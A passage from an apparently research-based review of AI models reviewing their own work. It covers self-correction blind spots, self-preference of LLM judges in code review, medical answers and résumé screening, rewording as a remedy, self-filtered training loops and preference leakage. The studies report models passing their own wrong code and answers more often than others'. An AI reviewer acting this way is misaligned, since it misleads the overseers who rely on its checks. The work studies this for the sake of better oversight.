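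Tsui traced the blind spot to training. Several widely used training datasets contain almost no passages in which a writer notices and corrects a mistake, so models learn to produce polished answers but get little practice correcting themselves. When Tsui briefly trained one small model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Reasoning models, whose training contains many corrections, had a small or even negative blind spot, meaning they corrected their own replies more often than the user's messages.

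This is compatible with the finding that more reasoning does not cure self-attribution bias, because the two studies measured different things. Tsui measured whether a model would correct an error without being asked, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked it to judge finished work. Tsui's blind spot also appeared with planted errors that the tested model had not made, while ratings of code rose mainly when the model had really written the patch. Training may therefore have largely removed the blind spot from newer models without removing the bias that matters for code review. The remedy in both studies is to move the work out of the model's own reply and into a message from somebody else.

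### How much a fresh session helps

In the code test by Khullar and colleagues, using a fresh session raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99, so a reviewer from another company could have added at most 0.01. In their online post, the researchers also compared how models in a fresh context rated their own patches and other models' patches, and found minimal leniency towards their own. They say the problem is relatively easy to avoid by moving the work into a new context.

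The 0.99 figure may overstate the fresh-context reviewer's ability. Each model wrote only one patch per issue, so its working and failing patches came from different issues. A reviewer could rank many pairs correctly just by recognising which issues were hard, without finding the fault in any patch. A reader of the post also noticed that nearly all the models seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered how well the ratings measured quality.

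*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Song asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review, under different conditions, the 30 Korean items with planted errors that were later used to compare Claude with GPT-5.4. Song scored each condition by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session that saw only the finished item scored 28.6%. A single review with the full history of the work scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review with that history scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh session.

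In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat every alternative. Song withdrew most of that claim in the revision, after an audit found one run with unverifiable records. The reviews from fresh sessions were also in English while the others were in Korean, which may have affected the scores in either direction. The modest advice that remains is for a team that wants a second review to run it in a new session.

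### Newer models in a fresh context

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested newer models on a harder task. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote code for requests drawn from 140 open-source Python projects. For each model, the researchers paired each of 109 wrong implementations with a correct one by the same model for the same request, so recognizing a hard request would not help a reviewer tell which code was wrong. All ten models then reviewed all the code. Each review ran in a fresh environment with the author's identity removed, and the reviewer could write and run its own tests.

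The reviewers were right only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Several of them still accepted more wrong code from themselves than from others:

| Reviewer | Share of its own wrong code accepted | Share of other models' wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |
| Four others | No clear difference | No clear difference |

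This is good evidence that a fresh context does not remove all leniency. The cause must lie in the code or in how the reviewer reads the request, because nothing in the conversation identified the author. A model that misunderstood the request when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way during review. It may also favour its own style (self-preference). The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it included no same-session reviews, so it does not show how much worse those would have been.

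The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14–34%) than of other models' correct code (45–61%). They approved about 30 percentage points more of their own work whether it was right or wrong, so they were roughly as poor at telling right from wrong in their own code as in other models' code. In the earlier study, by contrast, approval rose most for wrong patches.

Barring these models from reviewing their own code would stop some faults, but the result would depend heavily on which model reviewed it instead. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 95% of the wrong code it saw, so sending it a GPT model's change would let more faults through than self-review did. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) covered 12 GitHub issues. Models from another provider reviewed each patch, and the model that wrote the patch then decided what to change. No patch went from failing the hidden tests to passing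 them, or the reverse.

### Barring the session instead of the model

A rule that treats each session as a separate actor is much easier to enforce than a ban on a model reviewing its own work, because an organisation does not need to find out from vendors which model produced which change. It can comply without checking history records by building a review tool that always opens a new session and gives it only the finished work.

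Sessions also make the strict reading of the rule practical. One round of fixes requires four sessions instead of four programmers, and Song estimates that a review session reads about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with more than 50,000 in a typical session that produces the work. A new session for the second review would also not be committed to the first reviewer's verdict, but the team would have to tell it which fault the first reviewer found. None of these studies tested whether new reviewers for every round do better than one reviewer who returns.

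The tool has to ensure that the context is fresh. If it resumes a session or asks a follow-up question to the agent that wrote the work, the context still contains the work as the model's own output. Khullar and colleagues note that developers have a financial reason to prefer follow-up questions, because the model can reuse computation it has already done on the conversation.

Even a new session can receive the author's opinion of the work along with the patch. In one task in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a change to the Selenium project contained a faulty condition. The code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do, and all the models approved the change. They accepted the author's claim instead of checking the behaviour, and the review agents in this study seldom ran the code. A team could reduce this risk by giving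 the reviewer the user's original request but not the agent's summary of how it met the request. Comments inside the code are harder to withhold because the reviewer has to check them too.

### Gaps in knowledge

A fresh context gives a model another look at the work but no new knowledge. In the earlier formula for a reviewer's miss rate, s + (1 − s)u, a fresh context can lower u, the miss rate on ordinary faults, but not s, the share of faults in shared blind spots. If, for example, s is 50% and a fresh context cuts u from 50% to 20%, the total miss rate falls only from 75% to 60%, and it cannot fall below 50% however careful the reviewer becomes.

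Tsui's results on natural errors suggest s may be large. Besides planting errors, Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been able to catch some of the rest, but they probably could not have recognised many of them, whoever appeared to have made them.

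New information helps a model fix its work more than a fresh start does. Cuadron and Gupta told models that their work had failed verification, without saying why, and the models repaired between a third and a half of the failures in one attempt. Restarting in the same state without that message did not help. Naming the failed tests worked better still, and one round of it did about as much as three rounds of repeating that something was wrong. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, a team may therefore gain more from a test or a precise specification than from another session.

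### Testing a reviewer on other people's code

Developers often evaluate a reviewing model on a fixed set of patches that somebody else wrote, which can overrate the reviewer. With externally written patches, Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as the reviewer's own. With patches the reviewer had really written, the figures were 0.92 and 0.89. A developer who relied on the external patches would expect almost no mistakes and might set the pass mark too low. The comparison is imperfect because the plot behind it shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's, so the reviewer changed along with the authorship.

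Cuadron and Gupta's results do not have that weakness, and they show that the problem extends to fresh contexts. Their GPT reviewers accepted at most about half of the wrong implementations written by other models, but at least two-thirds of the wrong ones they had written themselves. Testing such a reviewer only on other models' code would therefore underestimate how often it accepts its own wrong code. A fair trial has to include patches by the model that will do the reviewing, presented in the same way as in the real reviews.

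## Language models scoring their own answers, before and after rewording

Several of the reviewers Cuadron and Gupta tested were more lenient towards their own wrong code, even though nothing in the conversation named the author. If the wording of the work reveals its author, an organisation could have another program reword it before the same model judges it. Rewording will help much less if the model applies the same standard for a good answer when it writes and when it judges. Researchers have tested this mostly on written answers to questions, which model judges now grade in large numbers.

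### Pairwise choices and rubrics

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers can affect the choice, so researchers often run the comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Under a rubric, the judge reads one answer and a list of criteria, such as "the response contains no commas", and decides whether the answer meets each one. An answer that meets three of four criteria scores 75%.

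In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges favoured their own answers considerably more when comparing two answers than when scoring each one separately against a rubric on the same tasks. They suggest that a judge can recognise its own answer more easily when it sees two side by side. Judges using a rubric still favoured their own answers, even where a short program could have checked every criterion.

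### Deserved and undeserved preference

A model that prefers its own answers when judging may be right to do so. Suppose that model J and a rival each answer the same 100 questions, and an answer key shows that J's answer is better on 70 and the rival's on 30. J then judges the answers and picks its own 80 times, on 68 of the 70 questions where its answer is better and on 12 of the 30 where the rival's is better. Only those 12 picks, 40% of the cases where J should have chosen the rival's answer, can count as bias.

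Even that 40% may overstate self-preference. J did badly on those 30 questions, so it may also be bad at judging answers to them, whoever wrote them. Suppose that a third model, K, also gave worse answers than the rival to the same 30 questions, and that J prefers K's answer to the rival's 10 times. J then picks the worse answer on a third of these questions even when neither answer is its own. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates, 40% minus 33%, or about 7 percentage points.

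Some language models overrate their own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, then judge their own answers against those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 picked itself as the winner in 73% of its contests, but should have won 66% according to the answer key. The weaker models underrated themselves.

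### The 2024 findings and a later control

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the idea of using models as judges in 2023, warned that these judges might favour their own answers. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this on news summaries. They reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries to some extent, and that those better at this favoured their own summaries more strongly. Other researchers took the bias as a sign that models have a form of self-awareness.

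These early tests did not compare the judges' preferences with an independent record of which answer was better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four well-known experiments with the control from the example above. Wherever a judge's answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and measured how much less the judge favoured the replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, the judges' general unreliability on such questions accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. In 44% of the experiments, the judge favoured its own worse answers no more than other models' worse answers.

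The 2024 result on news summaries did not hold up. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries nearly half of its vote, but it gave other models' inferior summaries about 20 percentage points more. The samples were small (59 and 104 summaries), and GPT-5 judged which summary was better, so this does not firmly establish the opposite bias. Larger models in other tests still clearly favored their own answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave 54% of its vote to its own wrong answers, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers.

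The part of the bias that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to something other than self-preference still matters for separation of duty. On the same mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B gave its own wrong answers 43% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 41%. The small difference shows little self-preference, but both figures show very poor checking. An organisation should not let this model check its own mathematics or other models' wrong answers to those problems. It needs a judge that can solve the problems, which a rule about authorship does not provide.

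### Twelve models marking against a rubric

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce outputs on three benchmarks and then judge all twelve sets. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the judging task is to determine whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective.

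The main measure looks only at failures, so a judge gets no blame for approving its own good work:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator leaves out the judge's own model family, since a judge may favour its relatives too. The counts for four judges on LiveCodeBench show how the ratio behaves:

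| Judge | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60 of 953 (6.3%) | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it also had by far the highest ratio. It caught almost every failure by unrelated models but missed more than a third of its own.

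Part of the ratio of 20 comes from the kind of mistakes GPT-5 makes, because a strong programmer's code tends to fail in subtle ways that any judge would find hard to see. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5's code with that of one capable rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the rival, which is still a large bias.

Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but only two of them were further above 1 than chance could explain. HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges. By that standard, after allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama models scored their own answers more harshly than others'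 answers. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals led to more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

The bias extended to related models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B passed failed solutions from GPT-5, another OpenAI model, at about nine times the rate for unrelated models, and was more lenient with them than with its own. A rule that barred only the exact model from reviewing its own code would let GPT-oss-120B review GPT-5's, which would do little to reduce the bias.

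Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote among five judges from five model families, which cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4. Some bias remained because the judges made some of the same mistakes. On tests that every model's code had failed, the judges still agreed with one another more than chance would predict, and whenever they agreed that a failed test had passed, they were making the same error.

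### The same answer before eight judges

Separation of duty changes who reviews a given piece of work, whereas the comparisons so far keep the same judge and change the author. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used newer models to test how different reviewers judge the same work. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them.

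For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its author gave it from the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If the others placed an answer fourth on average and its author placed it second, the bias was +2. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

Measuring bias by a simple win rate would have singled out the wrong models. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also put them first, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of the competition, but that was higher than any other judge placed them. Scores and ranks can also disagree. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It seems to have marked all the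 answers strictly, and its own slightly less so.

Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 when Ansari and colleagues showed them. Removing the list of marking criteria left it about the same, at 1.26. The test shows how much the result changes with the judge, but not whether the author or the other seven judges were closer to the truth, because doctors had not finished checking the answers.

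### Recognition, familiarity or shared taste

Researchers disagree about why language models favour their own answers when scoring. A model may recognise its own text, prefer any text that reads as familiar, or score answers using the same preferences and beliefs it used to write them. Each explanation predicts a different effect of rewording.

Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower the better a model could have predicted a text. For a text of N tokens it is

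perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model chose likely words when writing it. In 2024 Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, and proposed familiarity as the cause.

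Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity fully explains self-preference in nine open-weight judges. If it did, a judge would treat its own text and equally familiar text by others alike. Among the quarter of outputs least surprising to each judge, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. It was close to 1 on HealthBench (1.03) and IFEval (0.94), so familiarity could account for most of the small effects there. Length mattered more on code. The ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's outputs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

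Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity on other grounds. When models judged sets of story elements they had selected but not worded, they showed no significant self-preference once the researchers controlled for quality and for each judge's strictness. Each model had its own pattern of selection, so its own sets should have been the most familiar to it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because perplexity depends heavily on wording, which the experiment had removed. The researchers also found that an "own selection" label raises a set's score, so familiarity can't be the only cause of self-preference, but it may still be one.

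A more basic problem with the case for recognition is that models are often bad at recognizing their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed ten models short texts, written in equal shares by the ten, and asked each model whether it had written each text. Always answering no would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten, they did no better than guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in at least 94% of cases, although those families had written only 40% of the texts, and their stated reasons often linked good writing with these families.

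St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers put the question. Models recognise their own text better when they see it beside another model's text than when they see it alone, and the results also depend on the type of task. Panickssery and colleagues had used both pairs and single texts, while Bai and colleagues used only single texts. A model judging answers in pairs also sees two texts at once, so it may recognise its own answer there even if it fails to recognise its text alone.

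Recognition and preference are hard to separate, however. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim whichever text they consider better. They recognise their own text well against weaker models but do worse than chance against stronger ones, whose texts they claim as their own. When models compared pairs of texts, their answers to "which is yours?" explained 61% to 89% of the variation in their answers to "which is better?" The link that made recognition the favoured explanation in 2024 could therefore exist because models claim the text they prefer. Most models still recognised their own text slightly better than chance against equally capable rivals, so quality does not fully explain the results.

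To test whether recognising their own text causes models to favour it, St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to recognise their own text and then used them as judges. After training, two ranked their own answers higher, one by as much as 0.76 places, while the third mostly ranked its own lower. When the researchers trained a model to identify another model's text as its own, it ranked that model's answers higher, by 1.14 places in one case. This is the best evidence that a model's belief about who wrote an answer can make it favour that answer. But the training rewarded a model for choosing text in a certain style from a pair, and the model may have kept choosing by style when asked to judge quality.

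A model's preference for its own name does not explain why judges favour their own answers when they see no names, because a single line of text can reverse that preference. In a word-association test in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), GPT-4o showed no preference for the name GPT until an instruction identified it as ChatGPT. It then paired its name with the positive words more than 90% of the time. When the instruction identified it as Gemini or Claude, it preferred that name instead.

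A judge can favour answers that share its tastes without recognising who wrote them. A model that favours medical answers listing every possible cause will write such answers and also reward them. Likewise, a model that has learned a fact wrongly will repeat the error in its answers and reward it in others. Shared taste fits the leniency towards related models, and also the finding of Goel and colleagues that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. It does not explain a result from Pombal and colleagues on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge attributed to itself and 0.72 for its own code that it did not recognise. On current evidence, shared taste probably accounts for much of the favouritism, and recognition adds to it in some models and tasks.

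### What rewording removes

Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise who had written an answer while changing as little of it as possible. They took reading questions on which the judge model had chosen a wrong answer and a rival model the right one. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. In a check of 500 examples, 30 human annotators saw no difference in quality between the two versions.

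After this change, the judges recognised their own answers less often and were slightly more likely to pick the rival's correct answer over their own wrong one. Mistral Small chose correctly in 27% of these cases before the change and 34% after it, so it still preferred its own wrong answer about two times in three. GLM-4.5-Air went from 61% to 64%. Hiding the author can also lead a judge to reject some of its own correct answers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy over all questions fell by 2.8 percentage points, although six of the nine models became more accurate.

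Mahbub and Feng found that replacing words with synonyms changed a judge model's verdicts much more when one of the answers was its own than when both came from other models. This suggests that the synonyms didn't work just by making the answer slightly worse.

In a further test, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. This made the bias worse. With no difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own wrong one. It also became better at telling which answer it had written, presumably by picking the one it agreed with.

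Style still had some effect. When Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's prose to the rival's correct choice and the rival's prose to the judge's wrong choice, the three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct choice. Mahbub and Feng conclude that rewording cannot remove self-preference completely, because that would require a judge to decide without using its own beliefs about what is correct.

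*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested heavier changes of style and measured how much more favorably a model judged its own answers than neutral judges did. A rewrite in a more attractive style reduced this gap from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and a humorous rewrite reduced it from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. For larger models from the same families, the gap fell from 2–3% to just over 1%.

Results on code were mixed. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restructure programs without changing their output on the available tests. Llama 3.3 70B then preferred GPT-4o's correct program to its own wrong one in 50% of cases, up from 39%. Llama 3.1 70B's rate stayed at 37%. The outside model left the comments in the code unchanged, so some of the original wording remained.

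All these methods work on a model's stylistic fingerprint, the habits of wording and layout that distinguish its text from others'. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the pattern "not merely X but Y". Rewording can remove such a phrase but leaves a wrong answer in place, because correcting the answer would change the content as well as the wording. None of these experiments used translation, which would probably act like a thorough paraphrase and leave the shared belief in place, since it replaces every word but keeps the argument.

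It is also uncertain how much bias there is to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading test, two of the three models showed no remaining self-preference, and the third, Llama 4 Scout, retained 6.5 percentage points. On such a test, rewording may mostly change which answer a judge picks when it is uncertain.

### Résumés judged by the model that wrote them

In hiring, applicants use language models to improve their résumés, and employers use the same models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied how models judge résumé text that models wrote. They had several models write a new opening summary for each of 2,245 résumés, using the rest of the résumé as the source. People had written the originals before language models were in wide use. A model acting as judge then picked the stronger of the two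 summaries. Both described the same person, so only the writing differed.

After controls for length, tone and other features of the writing, the large models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point bias, which is equivalent to choosing its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B also tended to choose their own summaries when human annotators had preferred the applicant's.

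Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. The screening model chose four of ten applicants, five with summaries they had written themselves and five with summaries the model had written for the same profiles. Applicants with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with their own, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

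Much of this bias is probably toward machine-written prose in general. When the judge compared its own summary with another model's, the bias was far smaller and did not always favour the judge's own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. An employer who used DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o to judge summaries written by GPT-4o would therefore do little to help an applicant who writes without AI.

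Two remedies reduced the bias. The first was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and the second was a majority vote with two very small Llama models that had little or no self-preference:

| Judge | Bias before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Voting may help less than these figures suggest. If two coin tosses had replaced the small models, the bias would still have halved, from 82 to 41 for GPT-4o, because the tosses would often have outvoted it. The small models reduced the bias further, but the figures don't show whether the panel chose the better summary more often, and an employer would gain little from a fair panel that cannot tell good writing from bad.

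Xu and colleagues also covered a more common case, in which the applicant writes the summary and the model only improves its wording. The bias towards summaries a model had polished was generally weaker, but it persisted in most models and still exceeded 90 points in some on the measure without controls for quality.

### Reworded work under the rule

Whether object-based separation of duty lets a judge review reworded work depends on the test of sameness. Neither a digest nor recorded lineage follows the judge's favour reliably:

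| Change | Same digest? | Where complete lineage leads | What happened to the favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words of the judge's answer replaced (Mahbub and Feng) | No | To the judge | Fell a little |
| The judge's answer rewritten in another style (*Beyond the Surface*) | No | To the judge | Fell by roughly 30% to 60% |
| A rival's answer paraphrased by the judge (Mahbub and Feng) | No | To the rival and the judge | The judge favoured its own original more |
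| An applicant's summary improved by the judge (Xu and colleagues) | No | To the applicant and the judge | The judge strongly favoured the improved version |

A rule based on digests treats all four as new targets, so a judge could review its own answer after someone had changed two words, with nearly all of its bias towards that answer intact. A rule based on lineage bars the judge from reviewing its own answer even after a rewrite has removed more than half of the bias. The restriction matters even then, because the remaining bias is largely the most harmful part, in which the judge still accepts a wrong answer as correct.

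Lineage also handles the rival's paraphrased answer well, provided that rewording counts as writing. The judge has then contributed to both answers, so it may not compare them, and this avoids the arrangement that made the bias worse. In practice, lineage fails on the résumé. The applicant uses the screening model to polish the summary at home, but the employer's records begin with the upload. Tracing the document's history therefore leads only to the applicant, and the rule is applied as if the model had no part in writing it.

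An employer cannot repair that record, because the missing step happened on someone else's computer. But it can test the screening model by giving it pairs of summaries of the same person, one plain and one polished by the model, and counting how often the model prefers its own wording. An organisation that reviews its own models' answers can run a similar test with questions whose answers it knows. If a model judging its own answers passes far more of the mistakes than another judge does, rewording the answers first is a poor substitute for using the other judge.

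## A code model trained on data it generated and checked itself

When a model judge wrongly approves its own answer, the error usually affects only one result. If developers then train on the answers it approved, the next model learns the mistake and may write and approve more answers that repeat it.

### The training loop

The developers start with a code model and a pool of programming tasks. The model writes programs for the tasks, and a filter selects which to keep. The filter may be the same model, asked whether each program is good. The developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the programs that passed. The resulting second model writes its own programs, and the loop repeats.

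The loop can also arise without anyone planning it. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) point out in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* that AI-written code enters public repositories, AI tools increasingly review it there, and developers train later models on those repositories.

An invented example shows how an error shared by the generator and the checker survives filtering. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain slips it can detect on rereading, and 20 rest on a misconception, such as a rounding rule it has learned wrongly. When the same model filters the programs, it passes 90% of the correct ones and 30% of those with slips. It also passes 90% of those that rest on a misconception, because it still has that misconception when it checks them. That leaves 54 correct programs, 6 with slips and 18 with misconceptions. Programs with slips have fallen from 20% of the data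 to 8%, but those with misconceptions have risen from 20% to 23%.

If each new model makes mistakes in the proportions it was trained on, and the filter stays the same, the slips will almost disappear. But the ratio of correct programs to misconceptions will stay at three to one, so the share of correct programs can never exceed 75%.

Song and colleagues describe the effect of any filter with one formula. If p(c|x) is the probability that the model writes program c for task x, and r(x,c) is the probability that the filter accepts it, the next model learns from

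q(c|x) = p(c|x) × r(x,c) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the overall share of programs accepted for that task. If the filter accepts everything the model writes for a task at the same rate, r and Z are equal and cancel out. The next model then learns from the same mix of programs as it would with no filter. Song and colleagues prove this for a model that filters its own work, but the cancellation doesn't depend on who does the filtering. An outside reviewer who cannot tell good programs from bad ones is equally useless. They also prove the converse, that an AI reviewer is nearly as good as a sound outside reviewer as long as its acceptance rates stay close to the outsider's.

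### Five rounds with four code models

Song and colleagues ran the loop for five rounds on four open models, all small and old by current standards. In each round they selected 5,000 programs and fine-tuned the model on them. They compared five ways of selecting the programs:

- no filter;
- an outside check that the program compiled;
- an outside check that it was long enough and not too repetitive;
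- the model's own perplexity, keeping the programs it found most predictable;
- the model's own verdict, keeping the programs for which it most favoured the word "good" over "bad".

For the last two, the model wrote 20,000 candidates and kept about a quarter. None of the filters ran unit tests, and a program can compile and still give the wrong answer, so the experiment does not show what an outside check of correctness would have achieved.

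The main measures were HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. Each cell below gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt, for HumanEval+ and then for MBPP+. The last column uses whichever of the model's own filters did better on HumanEval+.

| Model | Before training | No filter, round 5 | Compile check, round 5 | Own filter, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% / 29.4% | 7.3% / 1.9% | 7.9% / 3.4% | 10.4% / 5.8% |
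| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% / 49.2% | 10.4% / 17.2% | 8.5% / 7.4% | 12.2% / 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% / 58.2% | 4.3% / 8.2% | 9.8% / 12.7% | 12.2% / 7.1% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% / 38.8% | 13.4% / 21.4% | 17.1% / 9.0% | 13.4% / 17.5% |

Every model got much worse under every filter. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, while StarCoder2 did best on MBPP+ with no filter. These rankings mean little because the reported results come from single runs, and the gap between SantaCoder's 7.3% and 10.4% is about five problems. Much of the decline also came early, with SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score falling from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round, both with no filter and with either outside check. The fine-tuning itself may therefore have caused much of the decline, before errors had time to build up.

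Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs checks that remain independent of the model, but their results support the narrower claim that the models' own filters were poor at removing bad code. In round 5, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder accepted from its own output passed a basic execution check, compared with 33.4% with no filter and 89.8% with the compile check. Under the perplexity filter, SantaCoder accepted 16.7% of its candidates in round 1 and 23.5% in round 5, while its HumanEval+ score fell from 7.9% to 6.1%.

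### What can prevent collapse

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Song and colleagues review earlier work in which mixing in enough real data could prevent it. In their own experiment, adding 5% fresh, verified examples did not help. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% when it trained only on generated programs that had passed the outside check.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reports that training on generated data worked when the data was checked by an outside verifier with more knowledge than the model, either a person or a better model. The paper proves this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, and demonstrates it with a generator of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, the digits were still clear with the verifier but had degraded severely without it. In the long run, however, training pulls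 the model towards the verifier's knowledge, so the verifier's misconceptions set the limit, as the model's did in the example of the 100 programs.

### Judges that favour their students

Shared errors matter in evaluating the new model as well as in filtering its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judge models favour models trained on data that the judges or related models wrote. Such favouritism would differ from self-preference because the judge did not write the answers it marks.

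GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another in pairs. For each student, the researchers compared its win rate before its own teacher with its win rate before the other student's teacher:

score = (win rate before own teacher − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

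If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, its average is 50%. Its own teacher's figure is 10 points above that average, so the student's score is 10/50, or 20%. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' scores. Because both judges compare the same students, one student being better than the other does not by itself raise the score.

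With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Either GPT-4o and Llama had no bias towards their own students, or they judged so similarly that each favored the other's student as much as its own. In the second case, replacing one with the other would satisfy a rule about authorship without making the judging more independent.

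Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| The judge's relation to the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was the judge's student, and reused the prompts it had trained on | 19.3% |
| The writer was the judge's student, and answered new prompts | 22.3% |
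| Same family and series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The bias hardly faded when the writer was the judge's student, which left the model under judgement two rounds of training removed from the judge. The bias also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model, and there was no threshold below which it vanished. The training method mattered a good deal. The score fell to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers that the student had written, instead of supplying the answers itself.

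The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so concealing who trained a model would probably not help. A small program trained to tell three students apart was right 82% of the time, which suggests that the students had picked up distinctive styles. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the bias, but correcting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples cut it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

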